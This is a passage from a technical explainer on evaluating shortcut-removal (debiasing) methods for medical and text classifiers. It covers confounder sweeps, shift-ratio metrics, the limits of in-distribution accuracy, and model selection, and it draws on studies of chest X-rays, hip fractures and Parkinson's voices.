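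Suppose the lungs indicate the right diagnosis 88 percent of the time, the scanner 90 percent and the hospital 95 percent. Their weights are 2.0, 2.2 and 2.9. Any two together outweigh the third, so the original classifier takes a majority vote. A correction that makes the hospital right only half the time reduces its weight to ln(1), which is zero. The corrected classifier then always follows the scanner, which outweighs the lungs.

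| Classifier | Confounded | Unconfounded | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 89% | 80% |
| Corrected for the hospital | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The corrected classifier's diagnoses now depend entirely on the scanner, so it would be right half the time at a clinic where scanner and disease are unrelated. Yet it passes every check described so far. Its scores are equal and high, and they beat the original classifier's on both sets where the hospital no longer reliably predicts the disease.

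Some patients are worse off even at the original hospitals. If the lungs and the hospital indicate the right diagnosis but the scanner indicates the wrong one, the original classifier is correct and the corrected one is wrong. Other researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi proves that in this model, correcting for more shortcuts never lowers the worst group's accuracy, though it can lower that of other groups. In simulations, 98.4 percent of the predicted losses occurred.

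Gowda and colleagues included a hidden second confounder in their simulations. Upsampling on the recorded confounder alone left the model performing more than 24 percent worse on the unconfounded and reversed sets. The researchers could presumably see this failure because they had generated the hidden variable and could change its correlation in the test data as well. A hospital could not do this with a real confounder it had not recorded.

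Evaluators can also vary other suspected confounders if the data record them. In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) introduced correlations of effusion with both sex and age, and tested on balanced and reversed sets. Only rebalancing and their own method generalised well, and their method had the highest accuracy on reversed data, at 70.4 percent. That method still requires someone to name the confounders in advance. Data from several unseen sources offer some protection against confounders that nobody has named, as long as those sources do not share the shortcut.

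The reversed set covers more than the hospital's name. Anything that differs between Boston and Stanford, such as image processing or the usual position of the patient, changes its relation to the diagnosis when the hospitals swap roles. The set doesn't cover correlations within each hospital, like the one between department and pneumonia at Mount Sinai.

Alavi points out that two causal models can produce exactly the same data and still differ on every group in which a shortcut leads to wrong predictions, so no method that only observes the data can rule out all hidden shortcuts. Gowda and colleagues' results support the claim that the corrected models do not exploit the difference between Boston and Stanford. Showing that the models are unbiased would also require knowing what else varies with the disease.

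## Varying the strength of the spurious correlation

The chest X-ray scores that Gowda and colleagues tabulated all come from networks trained on data in which hospital and diagnosis agreed in 95 percent of cases. The correlation may be weaker in other datasets, and it may take any value in a clinic. Researchers therefore vary its strength in steps, either in training or in testing. In a training sweep, they train a new model at each strength and measure how much bias results. In a test sweep, they test one trained model on data with different correlations to see how quickly its performance falls as the correlation moves away from the one in training.

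### Training at increasing doses

Gowda and colleagues trained networks at agreement rates of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The network trained on uncorrected images, called Simple, did well on the confounded test set at every rate. On the unconfounded and reversed sets, its performance dropped slightly at the weakest correlation and greatly at the strongest. Networks trained on upsampled or causally bootstrapped data scored about the same at all four rates. The pattern was similar for tissue slides and satellite images.

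Informative features, which also receives the confounder or the mediator as an input, performed well with the mediator at low correlations but failed at high ones. A likely reason is how the weights of the clues compare. As in Alavi's model, an ideal classifier gives a clue the weight ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often the clue is right. The simulated marker is right 95 percent of the time, so its weight is 2.9. The hospital's weight is only 0.6 at q = 0.65 and 1.7 at q = 0.85. At q = 0.95 it equals the marker's, so the two cancel out when they disagree and the classifier has to rely on the image.

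The same rule gives a full dose-response curve for a classifier that sees only the image. Suppose the lungs provide a score that follows a bell curve in each class, and that this score alone would classify 75 percent of patients correctly. Let d be the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations, here 1.35, and let h = ln(q / (1 − q)) be the hospital's weight. The ideal classifier's accuracy is then

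Φ(d/2 + h/d) when the hospital agrees with the diagnosis, and

Φ(d/2 − h/d) when it conflicts,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With balanced classes and hospitals, this gives:

| q in training | Confounded | Unconfounded | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 77% | 73% | 69% |
| 0.75 | 81% | 69% | 57% |
| 0.85 | 87% | 62% | 38% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 53% | 11% |

No classifier using the same two clues could score higher on the confounded sets, so the bias in this example comes from the data alone.

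Scores in the reversed column are hard to compare because the test set changes along with the model. A network trained at q = 0.65 is tested on a reversed set with q = 0.35, while one trained at 0.95 is tested on a much harder set with q = 0.05. In the example, the classifier trained at 0.65 would score 60 percent on the harder set instead of 69 percent, so about 9 of the 57 points between the top and bottom of the column come from the change in test set. Gowda and colleagues' reversed curves also combine the effects of changing the model and changing the test. Among the sets from the training hospitals, only the unconfounded set has the same correlation at every dose, so it gives the cleanest comparison.

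The unseen source also stays fixed, and Simple's score there fell as the training correlation grew. The ideal classifier's score would not fall, because the look of a hospital's images cannot separate patients who all come from one place. The decline suggests that networks trained on stronger correlations learned less about the disease. Images from the new source may also differ in how closely they resemble those of each training hospital, which would add noise to the ranking.

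Varying the strength of the correlation in the training data changes both the bias and the amount of information available to a corrected model. The effective sample size falls from 91 percent of the original at q = 0.65 to 19 percent at q = 0.95, so a drop in performance at high q could come from the bias or from the smaller effective sample. The performance of the corrected X-ray networks barely dropped, which suggests that neither problem was large on that task.

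### Harder tasks leave more room for bias

Gowda and colleagues also tested whether reliance on the confounder depends on how hard the task is. They used the unconfounded reference models described earlier to measure difficulty, then trained Simple at q = 0.95 and took the difference between its AUCs on the unconfounded and reversed sets. This gap was larger for harder tasks. With causal bootstrapping, the gap was similar for all tasks.

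The ideal classifier behaves the same way. When the lungs alone are enough for 75 percent accuracy, its accuracy is 42 points lower on the reversed set than on the unconfounded one. If the lungs were enough for 95 percent, the drop would be 10 points. The classifier gives the hospital the same weight in both cases, but clearer evidence from the lungs outweighs it more often.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of difficulty, because the researchers varied difficulty only by switching datasets, and the confounder also varied between datasets. It was a 90-degree rotation for faces and one set of X-rays, the hospital for tissue slides and the combined X-rays, and the country for satellite images. They report that the confounder was easy to detect in every dataset, which makes it a less likely explanation for the results. A stricter test would use the same images and confounder throughout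 and weaken only the signs of disease, for example by blurring the lungs.

For anyone judging a debiasing method, the result is a reason to include a hard task, where there is more bias to remove.

### Varying training and test data independently

Varying the correlation separately in the training and test data helps show whether accuracy fell because the model was more biased or because the test was harsher. *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2016) did this with 6,000 Twitter users. The task was to predict from their tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. The paper varied the share of men who lived in New York from 10 to 90 percent, separately in the training and test data. Accuracy fell from 85 to 60 percent as the difference between the training and test correlations grew.

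Landeiro and Culotta proposed a remedy called back-door adjustment. The classifier receives the confounder as an extra input during training, and at test time it averages its prediction over the possible values:

P(y | x) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) · P(u)

The adjustment changes the model, not the data, but the same experiment can test methods that change either. At the largest shifts in the correlation, a strong version of the adjustment was about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. It was at most about 2 points less accurate when the correlation had not changed.

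The researchers also examined the models without a test set, by counting the words with misleading coefficients at each correlation strength. A coefficient was misleading if it pointed to New York in a model of all users but to Los Angeles in separate models of men and women, or the reverse. The share of such words grew quickly with ordinary training as the training correlation became extreme, but stayed roughly constant with the strong adjustment.

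One of Landeiro and Culotta's plots shows how averaging can hide a bias. For each test correlation, it gives the accuracy averaged over all the training correlations. Some models are trained mostly on men from New York and others mostly on men from Los Angeles, so they learn opposite associations between gender and city. If these opposite biases are equally strong, they cancel out and the average is a flat line, even when every model relies heavily on gender. The companion plot avoids this problem by showing accuracy against the difference between the training and test correlations.

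### The shift ratio

Later work on clinical text describes the correlation by a ratio. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, define it as

α = P(Y=1 | U=1) / P(Y=1 | U=0)

An α of 4 means that the rate of positive cases at source 1 is four times the rate at source 0. If classes and sources are balanced, and source 1 is taken to indicate the positive label, these rates are q and 1 − q, respectively. Then α = q / (1 − q), and q = α / (1 + α).

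| α | log₁₀ α | q | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.09 | One end of the test sweep in Tan and colleagues |
| 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.17 | Training in Sheng and colleagues |
| 0.25 | −0.6 | 0.20 | Training in Tan and colleagues |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | No correlation |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.83 | Training in Sheng and colleagues |
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 | Other end of the test sweep in Tan and colleagues |
| 19 | 1.3 | 0.95 | Strongest training correlation in Gowda and colleagues |

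Ratios of 0.25 and 4 describe equally strong correlations in opposite directions. On a linear scale they lie 0.75 and 3 away from the neutral value of 1, but on a logarithmic scale they are equally far from it. Ding and colleagues spaced their test ratios evenly between 0 and 10, and noted afterwards that this left the points unevenly spaced on the logarithmic plot. The two 2026 studies, by Tan and colleagues and by Sheng and colleagues, space their ratios evenly in log α.

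The ratio α alone does not determine the strength of the correlation. Ding and colleagues trained on notes from two sources, with drug abuse appearing in 50 percent of notes from one and 20 percent from the other, so α was 0.4. Rates of 5 and 2 percent would also give 0.4. With equal numbers of notes from each source, however, the correlation coefficient between source and label would have a magnitude of 0.31 for the first pair of rates and only 0.08 for the second. Reports of α should therefore include P(Y) and P(U).

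### What has to stay fixed

A test sweep is informative only if nothing but the correlation changes. In *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, Landeiro and Culotta (2018) therefore keep P(Y) and P(U) the same in training and test data. If the share of sick patients changed, accuracy could change because one class is easier to classify than the other. If more patients came from a hospital with blurred scans, accuracy would fall even for a model that used no shortcut.

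Sample size also affects scores, because a model trained on more data usually does better and a small test set makes scores noisier. Ding and colleagues used 2,000 notes for training and 500 for testing in each of their 1,287 settings.

Meeting these constraints means discarding data. Suppose a dataset has 100 users, 25 in each combination of gender and city. A balanced sample in which 90 percent of the men live in New York can include all 25 New York men but only two or three men from Los Angeles. The whole sample has about 55 users. For the same reason, Tan and colleagues could use only 1,697 of the 16,282 records in one of their hospital datasets. When the correlation is strong, much of what a model can learn about cases that conflict with it may depend on a handful of examples.

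### Accuracy follows a straight line

For a fixed model, much of a test sweep is predictable in advance. With a for the accuracy on agreeing cases and c for the accuracy on conflicting ones, the formula from the previous section can be rearranged as

Accuracy = c + (a − c) · q

As long as each group keeps the same kind of cases, this is a straight line in q with slope a − c. Two test sets with different values of q are enough to draw it, and so is one set broken down by group. Further sets can reveal a bend, which would mean that something else changed between them. Sets drawn from the same pool share many cases, so they add less evidence than independent sets would. No such formula holds for a training sweep, because each point is a new model.

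The formula helps interpret a result from Tan and colleagues, who fine-tuned the language model BERT with ordinary training on three text datasets at log α = −0.6, then tested it at log α values from −1 to 1. Worst-group accuracy was nearly linear in log α (R² = 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97). They conclude that α is a strong indicator of performance under shift, whereas worst-group accuracy on data like the training data is not.

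The meaning of this result depends on how they define the groups. If a group were a combination of label and source, its accuracy would be the same at every q, and worst-group accuracy would be flat for any model, apart from sampling noise. Tan and colleagues never state their definition outright, but their appendix describes metrics for each source, so the groups appear to be the sources alone. Let r(y, u) be the accuracy for label y at source u. The accuracies of the two groups are

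Source 1: q · r(1, 1) + (1 − q) · r(0, 1)

Source 0: (1 − q) · r(1, 0) + q · r(0, 0)

Each is a straight line in q. Worst-group accuracy is the lower of the two at each q, so it is either straight or has a single kink where the lines cross.

Tan and colleagues plotted against log α instead of q, but this makes little difference over their range. For log α between −1 and 1, a perfectly straight line in q still has an R² of 0.99 when plotted against log α. Almost any model with a clear slope should therefore have a good linear fit because of the arithmetic alone. The fit does not measure bias, and an unbiased model could even have an R² near zero because there would be no trend to explain.

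The line can still be used to forecast performance. Tan and colleagues suggest estimating its slope and intercept before deployment, then tracking α in newly labelled data. This assumes that P(Y) and P(U) stay as they were in the test. If either changes, a forecast requires all four values of r(y, u).

### AUC follows a curve

AUC compares pairs of cases, so the correlation enters twice. Let A(u, v) be the probability that the model ranks a sick patient from hospital u above a healthy patient from hospital v. In balanced data, weighting each kind of pair by its share, as in the previous section, gives

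AUC = q² · A(1, 0) + q(1 − q) · [A(1, 1) + A(0, 0)] + (1 − q)² · A(0, 1)

The curve is quadratic in q. It is a straight line only if A(1, 0) + A(0, 1) equals A(1, 1) + A(0, 0), as it does for a classifier that uses only the hospital.

Simple's X-ray scores in the previous section implied values of about 1 for A(1, 0), 0.65 for patients from the same hospital and 0.03 for A(0, 1). These give the following sweep:

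| q in the test set | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The AUC at q = 0.5 is 0.58, but the midpoint between the two ends is 0.53, so the midpoint check for accuracy does not work for AUC. Three test sets with different correlations are enough to determine the curve, so testing more correlations is again mainly a check.

### Slope, area and what they measure

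Sheng and colleagues summarise a test sweep by four numbers. Let s(α) be the model's score at shift ratio α:

- The reversed-shift score is s(1/α) at the training value of α. It measures performance when the correlation is equally strong in the opposite direction.
- The absolute slope is the size of the coefficient in a straight-line fit of s against log₁₀ α. A smaller value means a more stable score.
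- The area under the shift curve is the average of s over the tested range of log α. A larger value is better.
- The adjusted integral is the average distance between s(α) and the score at the training correlation, plus 1 minus the score at the training correlation. A smaller value is better.

When s is accuracy, the area and slope give the same information as the level and the drop. If the range is symmetrical around α = 1, the area equals the accuracy on unconfounded data, because the values of q at α and 1/α always add up to 1. The slope over a range from −1 to 1 is about 0.46 times the size of a − c.

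The adjusted integral combines level and stability, but it adds little to the area. For any score,

Adjusted integral = 1 − area + 2 · (average excess)

The excess is how far s(α) is above the score at the training correlation, or zero where it is not above it. A model that scores highest at its training correlation has no excess, so its adjusted integral is 1 minus its area. In Sheng and colleagues' results, the adjusted integral and 1 minus the area differ by at most 0.008 for two of the three methods in all ten combinations of dataset and training correlation.

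The area also depends on the range of the sweep. If the range extends further on the side where the training correlation holds, a biased model's average goes up. Areas from different papers are comparable only if the ranges match.

### A flat line near chance

The three methods in that comparison are versions of the prompt method described earlier. PA learns both the task prompt and the confounder prompt in the ordinary way. LinPA learns both using a linear approximation of the network, and HyPA uses the approximation only for the confounder prompt. The table gives their results on online comments (Civil Comments), where the label is toxicity and the confounder is whether a comment mentions Black identity. The training α was 0.2. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, and guessing at random would score 0.5 because the data are balanced.

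| Method | Reversed-shift score | Absolute slope | Area under shift curve | Adjusted integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | 0.534 | 0.271 | 0.748 | 0.257 |
| LinPA | 0.536 | 0.029 | 0.552 | 0.464 |
| HyPA | 0.788 | 0.073 | 0.847 | 0.153 |

LinPA has the flattest slope of the three, but its average score is 0.552, so it is stable mainly because it has learned little about toxicity. It does no better than PA even on the reversed data, where PA's reliance on the confounder hurts most, so its flatter slope comes from performing worse elsewhere.

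HyPA is the better choice by a wide margin. Its slope is 0.044 larger than LinPA's, which is about the variation between HyPA's training runs. Its area is 0.295 larger, which is many times that variation.

The reversed-shift score can also favour a weak model. On MIMIC hospital records with the same training α, LinPA had the best reversed-shift score, but at 0.511 it was near chance. HyPA (0.443) and PA (0.413) scored below chance.

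The absolute slope also discards the sign, so a model that still relies on the confounder can get the same score as an over-corrected one. A signed slope, measured relative to the direction of the training correlation, would separate the two cases.

### Testing both directions

The correlation in the test data can be stronger than the one in training, or it can weaken and reverse. Ding and colleagues tested both possibilities with back-door adjustment, using a training α of 0.4. When the test α was below 0.4, the correlation was stronger in its original direction, and the adjusted model scored 0.01 to 0.02 lower than ordinary logistic regression. When the test α was far above 0.4, the correlation reversed, and the adjusted model scored 0.02 to 0.06 higher, depending on how the researchers represented the text. Testing only one side of 0.4 would have made the adjustment look either harmful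 or free of drawbacks. The loss would be expected from a working correction, since the shortcut helps most where the correlation is strongest.

Complete reversals also occur outside experiments. Landeiro and Culotta predicted speakers' parties from their speeches in two Canadian parliaments, one with a Liberal government and the other with a Conservative one. A classifier that learned from the earlier parliament to identify a party by the language of government would have predicted the wrong party in the later one.

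The direction of the training correlation also matters. Sheng and colleagues trained at α = 0.2 and α = 5, which are equally strong correlations in opposite directions. On the online comments, HyPA improved PA's reversed-shift score from 0.534 to 0.788 at α = 0.2, but only from 0.706 to 0.751 at α = 5. Testing only one direction would have shown a gain of either 0.254 or 0.045.

One possible reason is that each direction makes different groups rare. At α = 0.2, the training data contain few toxic comments that mention Black identity and few harmless ones that do not. At α = 5, the other two groups are rare. If some groups are harder to learn from a few examples, the two directions produce different amounts of bias.

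Tan and colleagues trained with the correlation in only one direction and recommend testing both. They expect performance to remain linear in the other direction unless one source is harder to classify. In that case, the lines for the two sources can cross, and a slope measured on one side of the crossing will not predict worst-group accuracy on the other side.

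## Why accuracy on data like the training data misleads

Every test sweep includes the correlation that held in training. The score at that point is the in-distribution accuracy, which engineers normally report. For the Parkinson's recordings in the first section, it was higher for the wrong model. Splitting the test cases by whether the confounder agrees or conflicts with the diagnosis shows why.

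### How a better model can score lower

Suppose debiasing changes a model's accuracy by Δa on agreeing cases and by Δc on conflicting ones. Its in-distribution accuracy then changes by

q · Δa + (1 − q) · Δc

A model that stops using the hospital usually gets worse on agreeing cases and better on conflicting ones. At q = 0.95, it must gain 19 points on conflicting cases for each point it loses on agreeing cases to keep the same overall accuracy. On unconfounded data, it needs to gain only one.

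Even a perfect correction therefore lowers accuracy on confounded data. The ideal classifier in the previous section, which combined the lungs with the hospital, scored 77 percent on the confounded set at q = 0.65 and 95 percent at q = 0.95. A classifier that used the lungs equally well but ignored the hospital would score 75 percent on both. The correction would appear to lose 2 points where the bias was weak and 20 points where it was strong.

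Little and Badawy made five such comparisons. The table lists them all, including the voice recordings and one digit experiment from the first section. In the simulations, each case is a point on a plane. Its vertical position depends on the confounder, and its horizontal position depends on the label or a mediator.

| Experiment | Confounded model, confounded test | Confounded model, unconfounded test | Deconfounded model, confounded test | Deconfounded model, unconfounded test |
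|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's voices | 90% | 57% | 73% | 69% |
| Digits, confounder recorded | 96% | 58% | 97% | 93% |
| Digits, confounder hidden | 94% | 52% | 94% | 86% |
| Simulation, confounder recorded | 97% | 73% | 95% | 91% |
| Simulation, confounder hidden | 98% | 50% | 85% | 84% |

Accuracy on data like the training data is a poor measure of how much the correction improves a model. In both experiments with a hidden confounder, the correction raised accuracy on unconfounded data by 34 points. On confounded data, accuracy fell by 13 points in one experiment and did not change in the other.

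In the simulation with the 13-point loss, the mediator matches the label 90 percent of the time, and a point's horizontal position reveals the mediator 93 percent of the time. A classifier that ignores the confounder can therefore be right at most about 85 percent of the time. The deconfounded model scored 85 and 84 percent, so despite the 13-point loss, it could hardly have scored higher without using the confounder.

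For the Parkinson's experiment, Little and Badawy took recordings from laboratories in the United States, Turkey and Spain and resampled them to strengthen the confounding. One laboratory supplied 90 percent of one class, another supplied 90 percent of the other, and the remaining recordings were evenly spread. A rule that identified the laboratory, and guessed at random for the one that favoured neither class, would be right 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the confounded classifier.

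The published scores also allow a rough estimate of what the correction changed, if accuracy at the neutral laboratory was halfway between the other two figures:

| Classifier | Laboratory points to the right diagnosis | Laboratory points to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 96% | 18% |
| Deconfounded | 74% | 64% |

The correction lowered the score by 22 points on cases where the laboratory predicted the correct label and raised it by 46 points where the laboratory was misleading. Only 5 percent of the confounded test cases were misleading, so the overall score on them fell. Because the researchers chose these proportions, the experiment shows how the ordinary score behaves under strong confounding, but not how strong the confounding was in the original recordings.

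For the digits, the same calculation gives a loss of about 3 points on agreeing cases and a gain of about 73 points on conflicting ones. The gain is more than 19 times the loss, so the ordinary score rose slightly.

A similar trade-off appears in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two such models on examples with misleading cues. As the training set covered more kinds of cue, accuracy rose on kinds that were not in the training set and fell on ordinary examples. The researchers suspect that shortcuts had been raising accuracy on the ordinary examples. However, the training sets with a larger number of misleading examples also had fewer ordinary ones, which could explain part of the fall.

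### Hip fractures and the patients around them

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change only the test set. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) did this with 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, about 3 percent of which showed a fracture. The team trained a classifier on 17,587 images and kept 5,970 from other patients for testing.

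Its AUC on the test images was 0.78. Classifiers trained on the same images could also identify the scanner model, with an AUC of 1.00, and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, with an AUC of 0.79. Such variables, which describe how the hospital handled the patient, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 without the image, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

To find out what the image classifier relied on, the team built four smaller test sets. Each contained the same 207 fracture images and about as many images without a fracture. For the first, the researchers chose the fracture-free images at random. For the others, they looked for ones that resembled the fracture images on a growing list of variables.

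| Fracture-free images chosen to match the fracture cases on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent fall | 0.67 |
| All of these and the hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

The random set serves as a control. It raised the share of fractures from 3 to 50 percent but barely changed the AUC, so the new class balance does not explain the later falls. Matching on age and sex alone would have made the classifier appear sound. With everything matched, the classifier did no better than chance (95 percent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58).

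The study cannot cleanly separate the effects of patient variables from those of hospital variables. Matching on symptoms also evened out the fracture rates on the two most used scanners, probably because staff send different patients to different machines. Some of the variables are also not spurious in the usual sense, since older people do break their hips more often. A classifier that detects age has therefore learned something true about risk without learning to detect fractures.

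The design of the classifier made this outcome more likely. The team shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels, passed it through a network trained on everyday photographs, and summarised the result in ten numbers. Scanner model was the best predictor of eight of those ten, so much of the classifier's input was information about the scanner.

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a model that Gale and colleagues had built from images of emergency patients in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 on both the random set and the fully matched one. The model located the hip joint and then analyzed it at much higher resolution, and it had about twice as many training images. The comparison is a little lenient because the Australian data included fewer variables to match on. Still, the result shows that a model that can detect the fracture can score well on matched data.

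### The case for the ordinary score

A hospital whose patients, scanners and referral habits match those in the training data has good reason to want the highest in-distribution accuracy. The correlation between scanner and fracture holds there, so a model that ignores it will make more mistakes. Badgeley and colleagues accept this for a system that works without a doctor, such as automated screening for eye disease.

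By the estimates above, the confounded Parkinson's classifier remains more accurate even if the correlation weakens, as long as the laboratory indicates the right diagnosis in more than about two thirds of cases. Someone who expects the correlation to change only modestly, without reversing, could reasonably keep that classifier.

The argument is weaker when a doctor combines the model's score with other information. If the score already reflects the patient's age, a doctor who then allows for age counts it twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with a formula that treats the image score and the patient's details as independent evidence. The formula reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. This small loss occurred without any change in the data, though real doctors may not reason like the formula.

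A broader defence comes from results on ordinary benchmarks. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on data like its training data and on data from a different distribution. They plotted the two accuracies against each other, on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent, and the models often fell almost exactly on a rising straight line.

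| Training data | Different test data | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |

Models stayed on the line when their size, training time or amount of training data changed. If this held everywhere, a debiased model that lost accuracy on data like the training data would probably lose it on other data too, and a second test set would be unnecessary.

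Miller and colleagues themselves report that it does not hold everywhere. On Camelyon17, the tissue slides that Gowda and colleagues also used, models with 95 percent accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 percent at a new one. This exception matters more here than the results on photographs, because debiasing is supposed to help when the hospital changes.

### Which models lie on the line

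Two classifiers can differ in how well they read the lungs or in how much weight they give the hospital. Reading the lungs better raises accuracy on both confounded and reversed data. If the lungs alone would give 75 percent accuracy, the ideal classifier trained at q = 0.95 scores 95 percent on the confounded set and 11 percent on the reversed set. If the lungs alone would give 95 percent, it scores 98 and 78 percent. These two classifiers lie on a rising line, although both use the shortcut. If the weaker one stops using the hospital, its scores change from 95 and 11 percent to 75 percent on both sets, which moves it along a falling line.

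Different architectures trained in the ordinary way on the same data may vary mainly in how well they detect the disease, whereas a debiased model and its baseline differ mainly in how much they use the shortcut. A line fitted to the architectures' results is therefore little help in predicting how the debiased model will compare with its baseline.

Experiments on Camelyon17 support this account. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten trained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, versions with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse at the new hospital. The differences were small under ordinary training but became obvious when sets of classifiers were trained with a penalty for relying on the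 same features.

The pattern disappeared when Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes, which is closer to how earlier studies had chosen their models. In four of five other datasets, including the one with birds on misleading backgrounds, they found that out-of-distribution accuracy fell to some degree as in-distribution accuracy rose. In such cases, a team that picks its models by in-distribution accuracy would discard the most robust ones.

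### Which test sets can reveal a shortcut

The rising line may also come from the test data. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. If a second hospital also X-rays its patients after inserting the tube, the shortcut will raise the model's score in a test there too, and the test won't reveal the danger to patients who have not yet been treated.

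*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the usual situation. It calls a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the shifted test data. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), argues that for a test to be suitable, the spurious correlation must reverse or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

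The two-clue example shows what "weak enough" can mean. At q = 0.95 in training, the ideal classifier beats the one that reads only the lungs on any test set where hospital and diagnosis agree in more than about 73 percent of cases. If they agree in 80 percent, the correlation is clearly weaker than in the training data, yet the ideal classifier, which also uses the hospital, would still be 81 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for the lungs-only classifier.

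The 2025 paper proves that accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark meets the paper's conditions. Its audit of leading datasets found that most still show the line, and so fail those conditions. If that is right, the many rising lines are evidence about the benchmarks and provide little evidence about whether shortcuts are harmless. This inference depends on which models are compared. As the two ideal classifiers show, models that differ only in how well they detect the disease can lie on a rising line even when the correlation reverses.

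A falling line is not conclusive either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce one. Labels taken from radiology reports contain many errors, so this could explain a falling line for chest X-rays.

Averages over a large test set can also hide a negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays and tested them on a fifth. Across the models, the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the fifth collection was 0.86. The researchers then searched that collection for a subset with the lowest possible correlation and found one of 55,000 images,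 77 percent of the total, on which it was −0.60.

A search for a falling line will tend to find one by chance, so the team selected the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets still showed the rising line, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation. The selected subset also made some clinical sense, since it had more disease of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, than the full collection. The result varied widely, though, and on a benchmark of sketches only about 6 percent of the images formed a clearly falling line.

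### Worst-group accuracy within the training distribution

In the BERT experiments by Tan and colleagues, reporting accuracy for the worst group instead of the average did not solve the problem. Across five training runs per dataset, worst-group accuracy on data like the training data did not predict worst-group accuracy on data with the reversed correlation.

Five runs are too few to establish that there is no relationship. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and runs that differ only in their random seed have similar scores. How accuracy changed during training is better evidence. In-distribution worst-group accuracy was high almost from the start, while accuracy on the reversed data rose slowly or even fell. No checkpoint closed the gap between the two, including the one that did best on the reversed data.

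The groups appear to be defined by source alone, which probably explains much of this. Positive cases were about four times as common at one source as at the other in training, so a classifier that recognised only the source would have a worst-group accuracy of about 80 percent. If the groups were defined by both source and label, its worst-group accuracy would be zero. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can score as well on worst-group accuracy as on average accuracy if the shortcut gives the right label for most cases in each group.

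More elaborate forecasts have a similar problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares algorithms that predict how well models will do on shifted data. The algorithms failed where strong spurious correlations defined the groups. With images grouped by category alone, five of the algorithms ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

### What the ordinary test is still good for

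In-distribution accuracy belongs in a report on debiasing whenever the model may be used under the training conditions, because it measures how much accuracy the correction loses there. The score is more informative when compared with that of a rule that uses only the confounder. The pneumonia network in the first section had an AUC of 0.931, while ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861, so the network must have learned something else as well. The confounded Parkinson's classifier scored below its laboratory-only rule, so its 90 percent accuracy is no evidence that it had learned anything about the disease. Beating such a rule does not show that a model has stopped using the confounder, since the pneumonia network did so while still using the hospital.

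Confounded test data also contain some conflicting cases, which an evaluator can score separately. At q = 0.95, a set of 1,000 balanced cases contains about 50 conflicting ones, or 25 for each diagnosis. An accuracy near 50 percent measured on 25 cases is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish an accuracy of about 18 percent from one of about 64 percent, but distinguishing 64 from 74 percent requires many more conflicting cases.

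## Tuning, model selection and fair comparison

Engineers use in-distribution accuracy to choose models as well as to evaluate them, which can distort a debiasing experiment before anyone reports a result. They try different hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not adjust) and save checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training). They then keep the candidate that does best on validation data held out from training and testing. If the validation data contain the same correlation as the training data, this step favours candidates that use the shortcut.

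Validation data without the correlation would avoid this, but anyone who had such data could also train on them. Tuning a method this way therefore relies on data that its users may not have. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained over 5,000 models to compare eight debiasing methods with ordinary training. For one image collection, the validation set held about 100 pictures in each of 16 groups, although each minority group made up only 0.5 percent of its class in the training data. Two of the eight methods also used the validation data for training. If a team has such a set, a fair comparison should let the baseline train on it too.

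### Which candidate each rule keeps
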